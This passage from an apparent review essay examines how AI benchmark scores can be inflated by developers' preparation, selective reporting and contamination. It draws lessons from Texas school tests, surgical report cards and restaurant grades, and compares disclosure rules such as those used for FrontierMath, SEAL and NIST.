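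After adjusting for age, Akhtar and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between how often a benchmark appears in developers' reports and its saturation, meaning how closely the top scores bunch together. If attention led developers to game benchmarks, the ones reported most often should saturate soonest. The result is weak evidence against this idea, because the number of appearances is a crude measure of how much a developer gains from a good score.

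### Why saturation is not manipulation

Scores can bunch together because models have mastered a task. Five models that can all do school arithmetic will score close to 100%, and the benchmark will be saturated even if nobody prepared for it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that saturation is a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery.

Manipulation can also make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five equally able models would each score 60% on a 1,000-item test. The saturation index would be 1, correctly indicating that the scores do not separate the models. If their developers then gained 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 points from preparation, the scores would range from 60% to 80% and the index would fall to about 0.04. The benchmark would appear to separate the models very well, but the differences in score would come only from preparation.

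If private benchmarks stayed unsaturated for longer than public ones, developers might be gaming them less, or the private questions might just be harder. To tell which, researchers would need an independent measure of the models' ability, such as a matched test.

### Scores before and after a test becomes public

Researchers can also look for inflation over time. If developers prepare for a test once it is public, later models should score higher on it than their other characteristics predict. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones to estimate the "capability boundary", the score that only 2% of models exceed for a given amount of computation in initial training.

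Most of the study's data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025. The study used models from one period to estimate a boundary, the score that only 2% of models should exceed at a given amount of computation, and checked it against models from the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 2%. The best models were therefore getting roughly the same scores from the same computation as before, even though the questions and the ranking were public. This is evidence against rapidly growing score inflation on those four benchmarks.

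It doesn't rule out inflation that was already present, because a boundary fitted to inflated scores will predict scores that are also inflated. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues detected benchmark-specific training in models released after November 2023, and the first period runs to June 2024, so this training had begun before the first comparison.

On the hardest problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. They might have had better training in mathematics or more practice for the benchmark, and the amount of computation doesn't show which.

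Zhang and colleagues also found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. The test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a small effect would be hard to separate from noise. The finding also doesn't address the effect of training on similar problems, which developers could have started long before the 2025 questions existed.

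Comparing scores from before and after a test's release is more informative than looking at a leaderboard once, but many other things change over the same period. Training methods improve, and developers may release models aimed at different users. To isolate the effect of publication, researchers would need a similar test that stayed private throughout.

### Choosing which benchmarks to show

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that 11 major developers highlighted 231 benchmarks when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement. A few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025.

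Suppose two models are equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, but the difference between their scores varies from one benchmark to another with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the first developer highlights the five benchmarks where its model does best relative to the other, it will show an average lead of about 6 points. The second developer can highlight a different five and show the same lead over the first. A reader who sees only one announcement will be misled, and reading both will not provide a common benchmark on which to compare the models.

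Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use highlighted benchmarks more for marketing than for scientific measurement. Their counts are consistent with this, but some of the variety in the benchmarks reported could have other causes. A company that sells programming tools has good reason to report different tests from one that sells a general assistant, and new benchmarks may appear only once because they came out late in the year. To measure how much developers hide, researchers would need to know which tests each developer ran but did not report, or run all the tests on all the models themselves.

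Developers have more reason to select results if high scores bring in money. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026) addresses the link between benchmarks and funding. A simple correlation between scores and funding wouldn't show that investors respond to scores, because better models tend to score higher and investors can try the products themselves.

Researchers could get around this problem by using the noise in leaderboard ratings. The two identical Cohere models were rated 17 points apart by luck, and many other models must have had lucky or unlucky ratings at launch. Researchers could estimate each model's luck by comparing its launch rating with a rating based only on later votes, limiting the comparison to developers that had tested a single version. If lucky models later attracted more customers or investment than equally good unlucky ones, the published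 score would be the likely cause.

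## Evidence from published scores in schools, hospitals and restaurants

Nobody has published AI benchmark scores for one group of developers and withheld them for a similar group. American states and counties have come closer to that experiment with hospitals and restaurants. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing hospitals' surgical death rates in the early 1990s while most states did not, and Los Angeles County put hygiene grades in restaurant windows from January 1998. Researchers can therefore compare behaviour before and after a known date, and in places with and without publication. The best-known school study, from Texas, has no such date, but it does have something else that AI benchmarking lacks, a second test of the same skills that schools had no reason to prepare for.

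### Texas schools

Students in Texas had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school. Its scores also affected teachers' and principals' evaluations, and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texas students' gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of students across the country. NAEP has no rewards or penalties and produces no scores for individual schools, so a school gains nothing by preparing for it.

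Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS, the Texas state test, rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. Texas scores on NAEP, the national test, rose by only 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, similar to the rise in the rest of the country. Roughly 30% to 40% of the TAAS gain therefore appeared on NAEP. Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception, because Texas's NAEP gains exceeded the national trend, but its TAAS gains were still larger.

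The extra gains were also uneven. On NAEP, the gap between black and white fourth-grade readers was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. On TAAS, it was about half as large and shrinking. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have prepared hardest for TAAS. Some strong students had also reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would narrow the gap even without extra preparation.

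A smaller study gives the most direct evidence about lost information. About 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took three other tests in science and mathematics a few weeks after the state's TAAS exam.

| Correlation between | Across students | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of the three other tests | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| TAAS and the other tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

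Correlations usually rise when researchers average over a whole school, because individual luck cancels out, but with TAAS they almost vanished. TAAS scores were still a reasonable guide to which students were stronger, but they were nearly useless for identifying the stronger schools. One explanation is that classmates get the same preparation, so it affects comparisons between schools much more than comparisons within a school. If AI developers behave like these schools, a benchmark could rank one developer's models sensibly and still be a poor guide to which developer has the best model.

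Klein and colleagues decline to generalise from twenty schools in one part of the state. With so few schools, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.45. They also say they don't know why TAAS and NAEP diverged, although they consider narrow test practice a plausible cause. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the apparent conflict with another team at the same research institute, which had praised Texas's progress earlier that year. But that team used NAEP scores as well, so its favourable conclusion isn't evidence that the much larger gains on TAAS were real.

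Texas released the questions after each test and wrote new ones for the next. Students couldn't pass by remembering old answers, but they could practise the question types because the format and content changed little from year to year. The study can't separate the effect of releasing questions from the effect of the stakes, and it has no earlier period of private scores for comparison.

### Surgery report cards

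In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but they could adjust only for what was recorded, and a surgeon usually knows more about a patient than the records show.

A surgeon can improve his published death rate by turning away risky patients. Suppose 30 of his 100 patients are severely ill in ways that the records miss, and 20% of them die, compared with 4% of the rest. His death rate is 8.8%. If he declines half of the severely ill patients, the rate falls to 6.8%, although he operates no better than before.

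Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, both for patients who had bypass surgery and for patients who had heart attacks. Hospitals can choose whom to accept for bypass surgery, but they have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. The heart-attack group therefore includes people who might have needed surgery but whom surgeons declined.

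After publication, the patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were a healthier group than before, relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital use in the year before surgery, which the study treats as a sign of illness, fell by 3.7% to 5.3%. There was no such fall among heart-attack patients. In a survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

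The death rate among bypass patients fell by about 1 percentage point. Earlier researchers, who studied only patients who had the operation, took similar falls as evidence that surgery had improved greatly. But among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points. The average rate for all heart-attack patients was roughly 9%. Deaths among all heart-attack patients rose by 0.45 percentage points, which could plausibly be due to chance.

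The published measure improved while the sickest patients did worse, but this doesn't mean the report cards were uninformative. Sicker heart-attack patients shifted towards teaching hospitals, which suggests that the cards helped some people find more suitable care. The study also measured patients' health and treatment costs, not how well a published death rate predicted a hospital's real quality.

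The question closest to the one about AI leaderboards is whether the report cards had to be public to have these effects. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), on the blog Healthcare Economist, concludes from this study and a later one that report cards change patient selection and quality of care only when the public can see them. If that is right, keeping scores private would remove a reason to game them and a reason to improve. But Dranove and colleagues compared having public report cards with having no similar ones, so their results can't show what private cards would have done.

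Their estimates also depend on only two states, though the worse outcomes for sick patients remained when the comparison group was just three neighbouring states. The estimates cover at most the first four years, which may be too short for hospitals to have improved their surgery or for poor surgeons to have left.

Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of patient selection in California and Wisconsin, which reported deaths by illness instead of by operation. This is weak evidence, because those report cards used cruder data and California's began only in 1994. The result still fits the explanation, since hospitals can't turn away heart attack patients as easily as they can decline to operate.

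### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards. A restaurant got an A for 90 or more points out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. The health department already had the scores, so this case is the closest to simply showing an existing score to more people.

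Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. The county changed its scoring rules during this period, and one change alone added about 8 points to the average score. After allowing for these changes, Jin and Leslie estimate that hygiene grade cards raised scores by 4.4 points (5.3%) where restaurants had to display them and by 3.25 points where display was optional.

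Hygiene grade cards gave restaurant customers information they had previously lacked, and customers used it. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, where restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

The health department may also have lost some information. Scores were smoothly distributed before the cards, but afterwards a large spike appeared at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was just short of an A. The department then had more trouble telling a real 90 from an inflated one. Frankel and Kartik's theory predicts that new users of a score will learn something from it while the existing user learns less. Ekmekci and colleagues'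 model also predicts the most manipulation at the score where a decision changes, although here the inspectors seem to have manipulated the scores on the restaurants' behalf.

Grades can become less informative even if every kitchen really becomes cleaner. According to the Transparency Policy Project, 58% of the county's restaurants had an A when the programme began and 83% had one by 2003. If a customer picked two restaurants at random, the chance that exactly one had an A fell from 49% to 28%. The grade therefore became less useful for choosing between restaurants, as happens with a saturated benchmark.

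To find out whether kitchens had become cleaner, Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions for food-related illness, which inspectors couldn't influence. They estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced these admissions by 20%. Simon, Leslie and colleagues later estimated a reduction of 13.1% in the first year.

These estimates have not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records back to 1983 and collected separate reports of illness. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the county introduced grades, and that illness was already falling when the cards appeared. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

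Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had just introduced grades, and found the same apparent effect. When they used those counties as the comparison group and added a term missing from the original statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the fall is not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that the decline began in 1994 and was nearly identical across a region of 55,000 square miles. Their argument is more convincing because a local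 grading rule could hardly have had the same immediate effect as far away as San Diego.

The corrected analysis doesn't rule out a health benefit from grades. For compulsory display, its 95% interval runs from about an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, but the correction removes the best outside evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens.

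Evidence from New York City is more favourable. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports on a study that compared salmonella infections in the city with those in the rest of the state. This kind of comparison went wrong in California, so the study's value depends on whether infections in the city and the rest of the state would have followed the same trend without the grades.

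### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Three differences help to explain why publication had such different results.

| | Texas tests | Surgery report cards | Los Angeles grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| An easy way to a better score | Practising the question types | Operating on healthier patients | Fixing violations, or getting a lenient inspector |
| Independent measure | NAEP | Health of all heart-attack patients | Hospital admissions, which the outbreak distorted |
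| Control over what counted | Limited, through which students took the test | Considerable, through which patients had surgery | Little, because inspectors chose when to visit |

Like Texas teachers, AI developers train for a known test format and often run the test themselves. But a model can memorise far more than a student can, as Baidu's did with HumanEval, and Texas students faced new questions every year. The Texas results are therefore a better guide to benchmarks that regularly replace their questions. They suggest that replacing questions won't prevent score inflation if the new ones closely resemble the old ones. Benchmarks that keep the same public questions are easier to game than TAAS was.

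However, schools probably gave up more real learning to prepare for tests than AI developers do to prepare for benchmarks. TAAS practice took time from other subjects, while a developer with enough computing power can train for many benchmarks at once, and some of that training builds real ability.

An AI version of NAEP would be hard to publish. Schools had no reason to game NAEP partly because it gave no school a score, but buyers of AI need a score for each model. Texas could not go back and test the fourth-graders of 1994, but AI evaluators can give the same new test to this year's models and to those from four years ago, if the old models are still available.

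Developers who withhold bad results make published scores less informative, as do surgeons who decline risky patients, though withholding a result doesn't hurt anyone in the way that refusing an operation can. An evaluator can give every model the same tasks, so she doesn't need the adjustments that hospital scores require for differences between patients. But she still can't see the versions that a developer tried and discarded. Reporting results for all of those versions would be like reporting outcomes for everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery.

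Restaurants differ most from AI developers. Inspectors deduct fixed points for listed violations, such as 5 for badly washed utensils, and washing utensils properly to prepare for an inspection makes them clean. Preparing for a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model will do a buyer's work well, unless the benchmark's tasks are that work. Even then, a restaurant has to stay clean because it doesn't know when the inspector will come, whereas a developer usually knows which public tests its next model will face.

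## Disclosure rules in use and what each preserves

Companies that submit face-recognition software to NIST know what the test will measure but never see the photographs it uses. NIST publishes each product's error rates and often keeps the photographs secret even after the test has finished. It can keep the photographs on its own computers because the companies send it their software. People who test language models usually send their questions to the developer's computers instead, which makes the questions much harder to keep secret.

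Truong and colleagues compare NIST's rules with those of four other tests.

| Test | Questions | What the public sees | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Secret while in use | Specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades | College Board |
| NIST face recognition | Secret, often permanently | Test protocols, error rates and differences between demographic groups | A government institute with no products to sell |
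| SEAL | Secret | Scores, general method and broad subject areas | Scale AI, which also supplies training data to developers |
| Chatbot Arena | Written by visitors as they vote | Ranking method, votes and past conversations | The leaderboard's operators |
| HELM | Public, except for some medical items | Questions, model outputs and scoring code | Stanford University |

NIST and SEAL both hide their questions, but Scale AI, which runs SEAL, has a conflict of interest that NIST doesn't. A developer that buys practice tasks from Scale might do well on SEAL because the same company wrote both, even if nobody leaked a question. Outsiders can't check this because they can't see the practice tasks or SEAL's questions to compare them. HELM's questions are public, so anyone can check its results, but developers can also train on the questions. Truong and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena's requests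 as private but also say that Arena releases them all. Arena's protection therefore comes from new requests being hard to predict, and it is only partial because visitors repeat some requests from month to month.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public, which is close to what the SAT and NIST already do. But Truong and colleagues also want leaderboards to hide the formula that turns answers into a ranking. That would make it harder for developers to work out which tasks to train on, but buyers would no longer know how first place was determined. An evaluator can get some of the same protection by publishing a formula that is hard to game, such as mean win rate.

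*The Benchmark Ceiling* makes a similar recommendation, based on a mathematical model in which publishing test items makes a benchmark lose its value faster and publishing its procedures helps renew it. Both effects are assumptions of the model, so it sets out the argument clearly but isn't evidence for it.

### Secret before the test, public afterwards

In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an occasional exam whose tasks would stay secret until it was over. The organisers would first publish a syllabus with the time limits, answer formats and rules on tools, but not the kinds of task. They would then encrypt the tasks and publish a digital fingerprint of the file. Each developer would commit to a final version of its model before the exam, and the organisers would run all the models with the same software and settings. Afterwards they would release the tasks and the scoring code.

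Committing in advance removes most of the benefit of selective reporting. A developer could still use other tests to choose among 27 versions, but a version that got lucky on those tests would be no more likely than the others to get lucky on the exam. Releasing the tasks afterwards would let outsiders look for faulty ones, which they can't do with SEAL.

Cruz and Aji haven't run a pilot, and they acknowledge several weaknesses. If a developer provides only online access to its model, it could change the model or add undisclosed tools during the exam without the organisers knowing. The organisers would therefore list these results separately from those of models they had run themselves. Most of the strongest models would be on the less trustworthy list. With only a few tasks, the ranking would also depend heavily on which ones the committee chose.

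Another problem is that the results of a yearly exam would often come too late. Buyers on marketplaces such as OpenRouter switch models so quickly that many would already have replaced the versions tested. Developers could also study each released exam to prepare for the next, as Texas schools did.

### A working example of partial release

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests translation and the ability to spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. It keeps its questions secret permanently but publishes nearly everything else, including its methods, exact prompts, a regularly updated leaderboard, and ten to twenty sample grammar items per language that were never used in the live test.

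The samples show readers the format but could mislead them about the difficulty. Burkert and colleagues chose the live sentences because models tended to get them wrong. The best model scores only 0.36 on these, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 0.94 on sentences that weren't selected this way. If the samples resemble the unselected sentences, the test will look far easier than it is.

The live questions aren't completely secret either, because Burkert and colleagues have to send them to a developer's servers to test its model. The researchers ask for terms that forbid storing the questions or training on them, but not every company offers such terms. They also keep using the same questions, so more companies receive them over time.

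The grammar questions are released without answers, and half of the sentences are correct, so a model that accidentally trained on them would probably learn little. A developer that wanted to cheat could pay linguists to mark all of the roughly 3,000 sentences for very little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Withholding the answers therefore protects much better against accidental contamination than against deliberate cheating.

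### Errors that only the owner can find

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, shows how long errors can survive in a secret test. Epoch has published only 12 of the problems. In the original release, it estimated that 7% of the benchmark's problems were faulty, according to Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

The true figure was about six times as high. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people were checking them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, dated 12 June 2026, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. So Epoch found the errors itself, about 19 months after announcing the benchmark.

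According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings similar. A buyer choosing the best model therefore lost little, but anyone using the scores to judge how close models were to mastering the problems was badly misled. Epoch had once estimated that the models of the day could reach at most 70%. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%, so the errors may explain part of the models' apparent limit.

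Corrections can change comparisons between models too. Cruz and Aji describe a corrected version of GSM8K, the public arithmetic test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Outside researchers could make these corrections because the questions were public.

AI-assisted reviews should make it easier for owners to check their secret tests. But readers still have to trust the owner to look for errors and admit them, as Epoch did.

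### Hidden funding and access

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't say that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and a new version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding.

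Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the details. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch called the lack of openness a mistake and said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

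An OpenAI employee, quoted by the forum user bruce, said the company had not trained o3 on FrontierMath or on any data aimed at it. The employee said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after finalizing o3's training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score was accurate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until the held-out set was ready.

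Both companies' accounts may be true, but readers in December 2024 couldn't consider the arrangement because they didn't know OpenAI owned the test. Meyer (2025), in *Fortune*, quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus as saying that if OpenAI isn't transparent, "we should not take them seriously".

A developer that promises not to train on the problems can still use them to choose among experimental versions of a model. OpenAI has denied doing this for o1 and o3, but its statement doesn't cover later models. Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. Their argument is a fair criticism of the secrecy, but it doesn't show that any particular score was inflated.

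Held-out problems provide a partial check on whether having the solutions raises a developer's scores. By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems in the main set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of these and 42% of the other 53. Epoch reports that this difference is not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that access made no difference. The standard error of the gap is about 7.6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 25 points. Each group would need roughly 770 problems for a 5-point gap to be statistically significant.

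On the 48 unpublished problems in the hardest tier, the gap was reversed, with GPT-5.4 Pro solving 25% of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the other 20. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro scored 18% and 50%, which Epoch describes as no evidence of overfitting. But the 20 held-out problems may be easier, which could hide some inflation.

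Epoch could use other developers' models to check whether OpenAI's scores are inflated or the problems it can see are easier, since OpenAI is the only developer with access to the solutions. If Anthropic's and Google's models did equally well on both groups of problems while OpenAI's did much better on the ones it could see, access would be the likely reason.

A model that had memorised a wrong answer from a faulty answer key would lose a point when Epoch corrected the key. Scores generally rose after the corrections, which is weak evidence against widespread memorisation. Epoch could make this evidence much stronger by publishing how often each developer's models gave the old, wrong answers.

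OpenAI has received the text of all 48 problems in the hardest tier, including the 20 that Epoch was holding out, but not the solutions to those 20. Epoch had technical trouble with its usual testing method, so it tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the problems on the ChatGPT website.

Epoch AI has since built a benchmark that needs no secrecy, using open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them, and a computer can check a proof written in the formal language Lean. But this works only for unsolved problems whose answers are easy to check, which rules out most of the work that buyers want done.

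### Disclosures that help readers discount a score

Knowing how many attempts went into a score can change how readers interpret it. GPT-5.4 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.4 both scored 38% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but Epoch gave the ordinary model ten attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Knowing how many versions were tested is equally useful, as the private variants on Chatbot Arena showed.

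Test settings can matter just as much. A comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported a score of 32% for its o3-mini model, while Epoch reported 11%. Without full details of both tests, a buyer can't tell which score is closer to what she would get. Epoch now publishes its prompt, the tools it provides and its limit of one million tokens per problem (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes). This lets a buyer see whether the score depends on more computing than she could afford.

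Outsiders find it much harder to check claims about training data. A developer can report that it decontaminated its data, meaning that it searched for test items and removed them. But a search for exact copies misses reworded questions and similar practice problems. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing its main public datasets. A list of datasets would only show outsiders where to look for leaked items, but without one they have to rely on the developer's word.

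The most detailed reporting standard in this area is STREAM, a checklist for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, fully describing how the developer got the model to perform its best, and saying what evidence would overturn the conclusions.

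Developers could improve their reports a lot just by copying one another. All three reports included a version of the same virology test. Google gave margins of error but no human scores for comparison, while the other two gave human scores but no margins of error. Anthropic also used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and published none of the questions. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 9 points.

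The virology test also shows how a choice of settings can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, and so would have underestimated a dangerous ability.

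The review is limited because the three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers couldn't have followed it. McCaslin had also led the work on STREAM, though two analysts scored most of the tests independently and the companies had a chance to object. The checklist covers the exact model version and the number of test runs, but not the number of versions the developer discarded or a check for contamination. It would need both to be a good standard for tests on which developers want high scores.

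Evaluators who run the tests themselves can disclose the settings and how many versions each developer submitted to them without relying on the developer, but only the developer knows what it trained on and what it tested in private.

| What someone discloses | Effect on the cost of gaming | Effect on readers' ability to discount a score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, to a larger audience | None, but gaming pays more | Little | Theory, and restaurant grades in Los Angeles; no direct test in AI |
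| More precise scores | Little, but gaming can pay more near a cutoff | Removes luck, not manipulation | Theory |
| Live questions and answers | Large fall | Outsiders can find errors and leaks | Models reciting HumanEval; corrections to GSM8K |
| Questions, after the test | None for that test; a fall for similar later ones | Outsiders can find errors, but late | Texas schools; proposal by Cruz and Aji |
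| A few unused sample questions | Very small fall | Shows the format, but perhaps not the difficulty | Burkert and colleagues |
| Test design | Small fall, because it can reveal what the test omits | Shows whether the test suits the reader's purpose | Practice at the SAT and NIST; theory |
| Funding and access to the test | None | Shows which scores need an independent check | FrontierMath |
| Number of versions and attempts | None, but extra attempts gain less | Large improvement, since readers can estimate the luck | Calculation; identical models on Chatbot Arena; GPT-5.4 on FrontierMath |
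| Settings and computing budget | Makes flattering settings harder to hide | Large improvement | o3-mini on FrontierMath; o3 on the virology test |
| Decontamination reports | A rise only if outsiders can check them | Some help with copied questions, none with similar practice problems | Leaks that exact matching missed in HumanEval+ |
| Results on held-out questions | None, if the questions stay secret | Good with many questions and a control for difficulty, otherwise weak | FrontierMath; MCP-Atlas |
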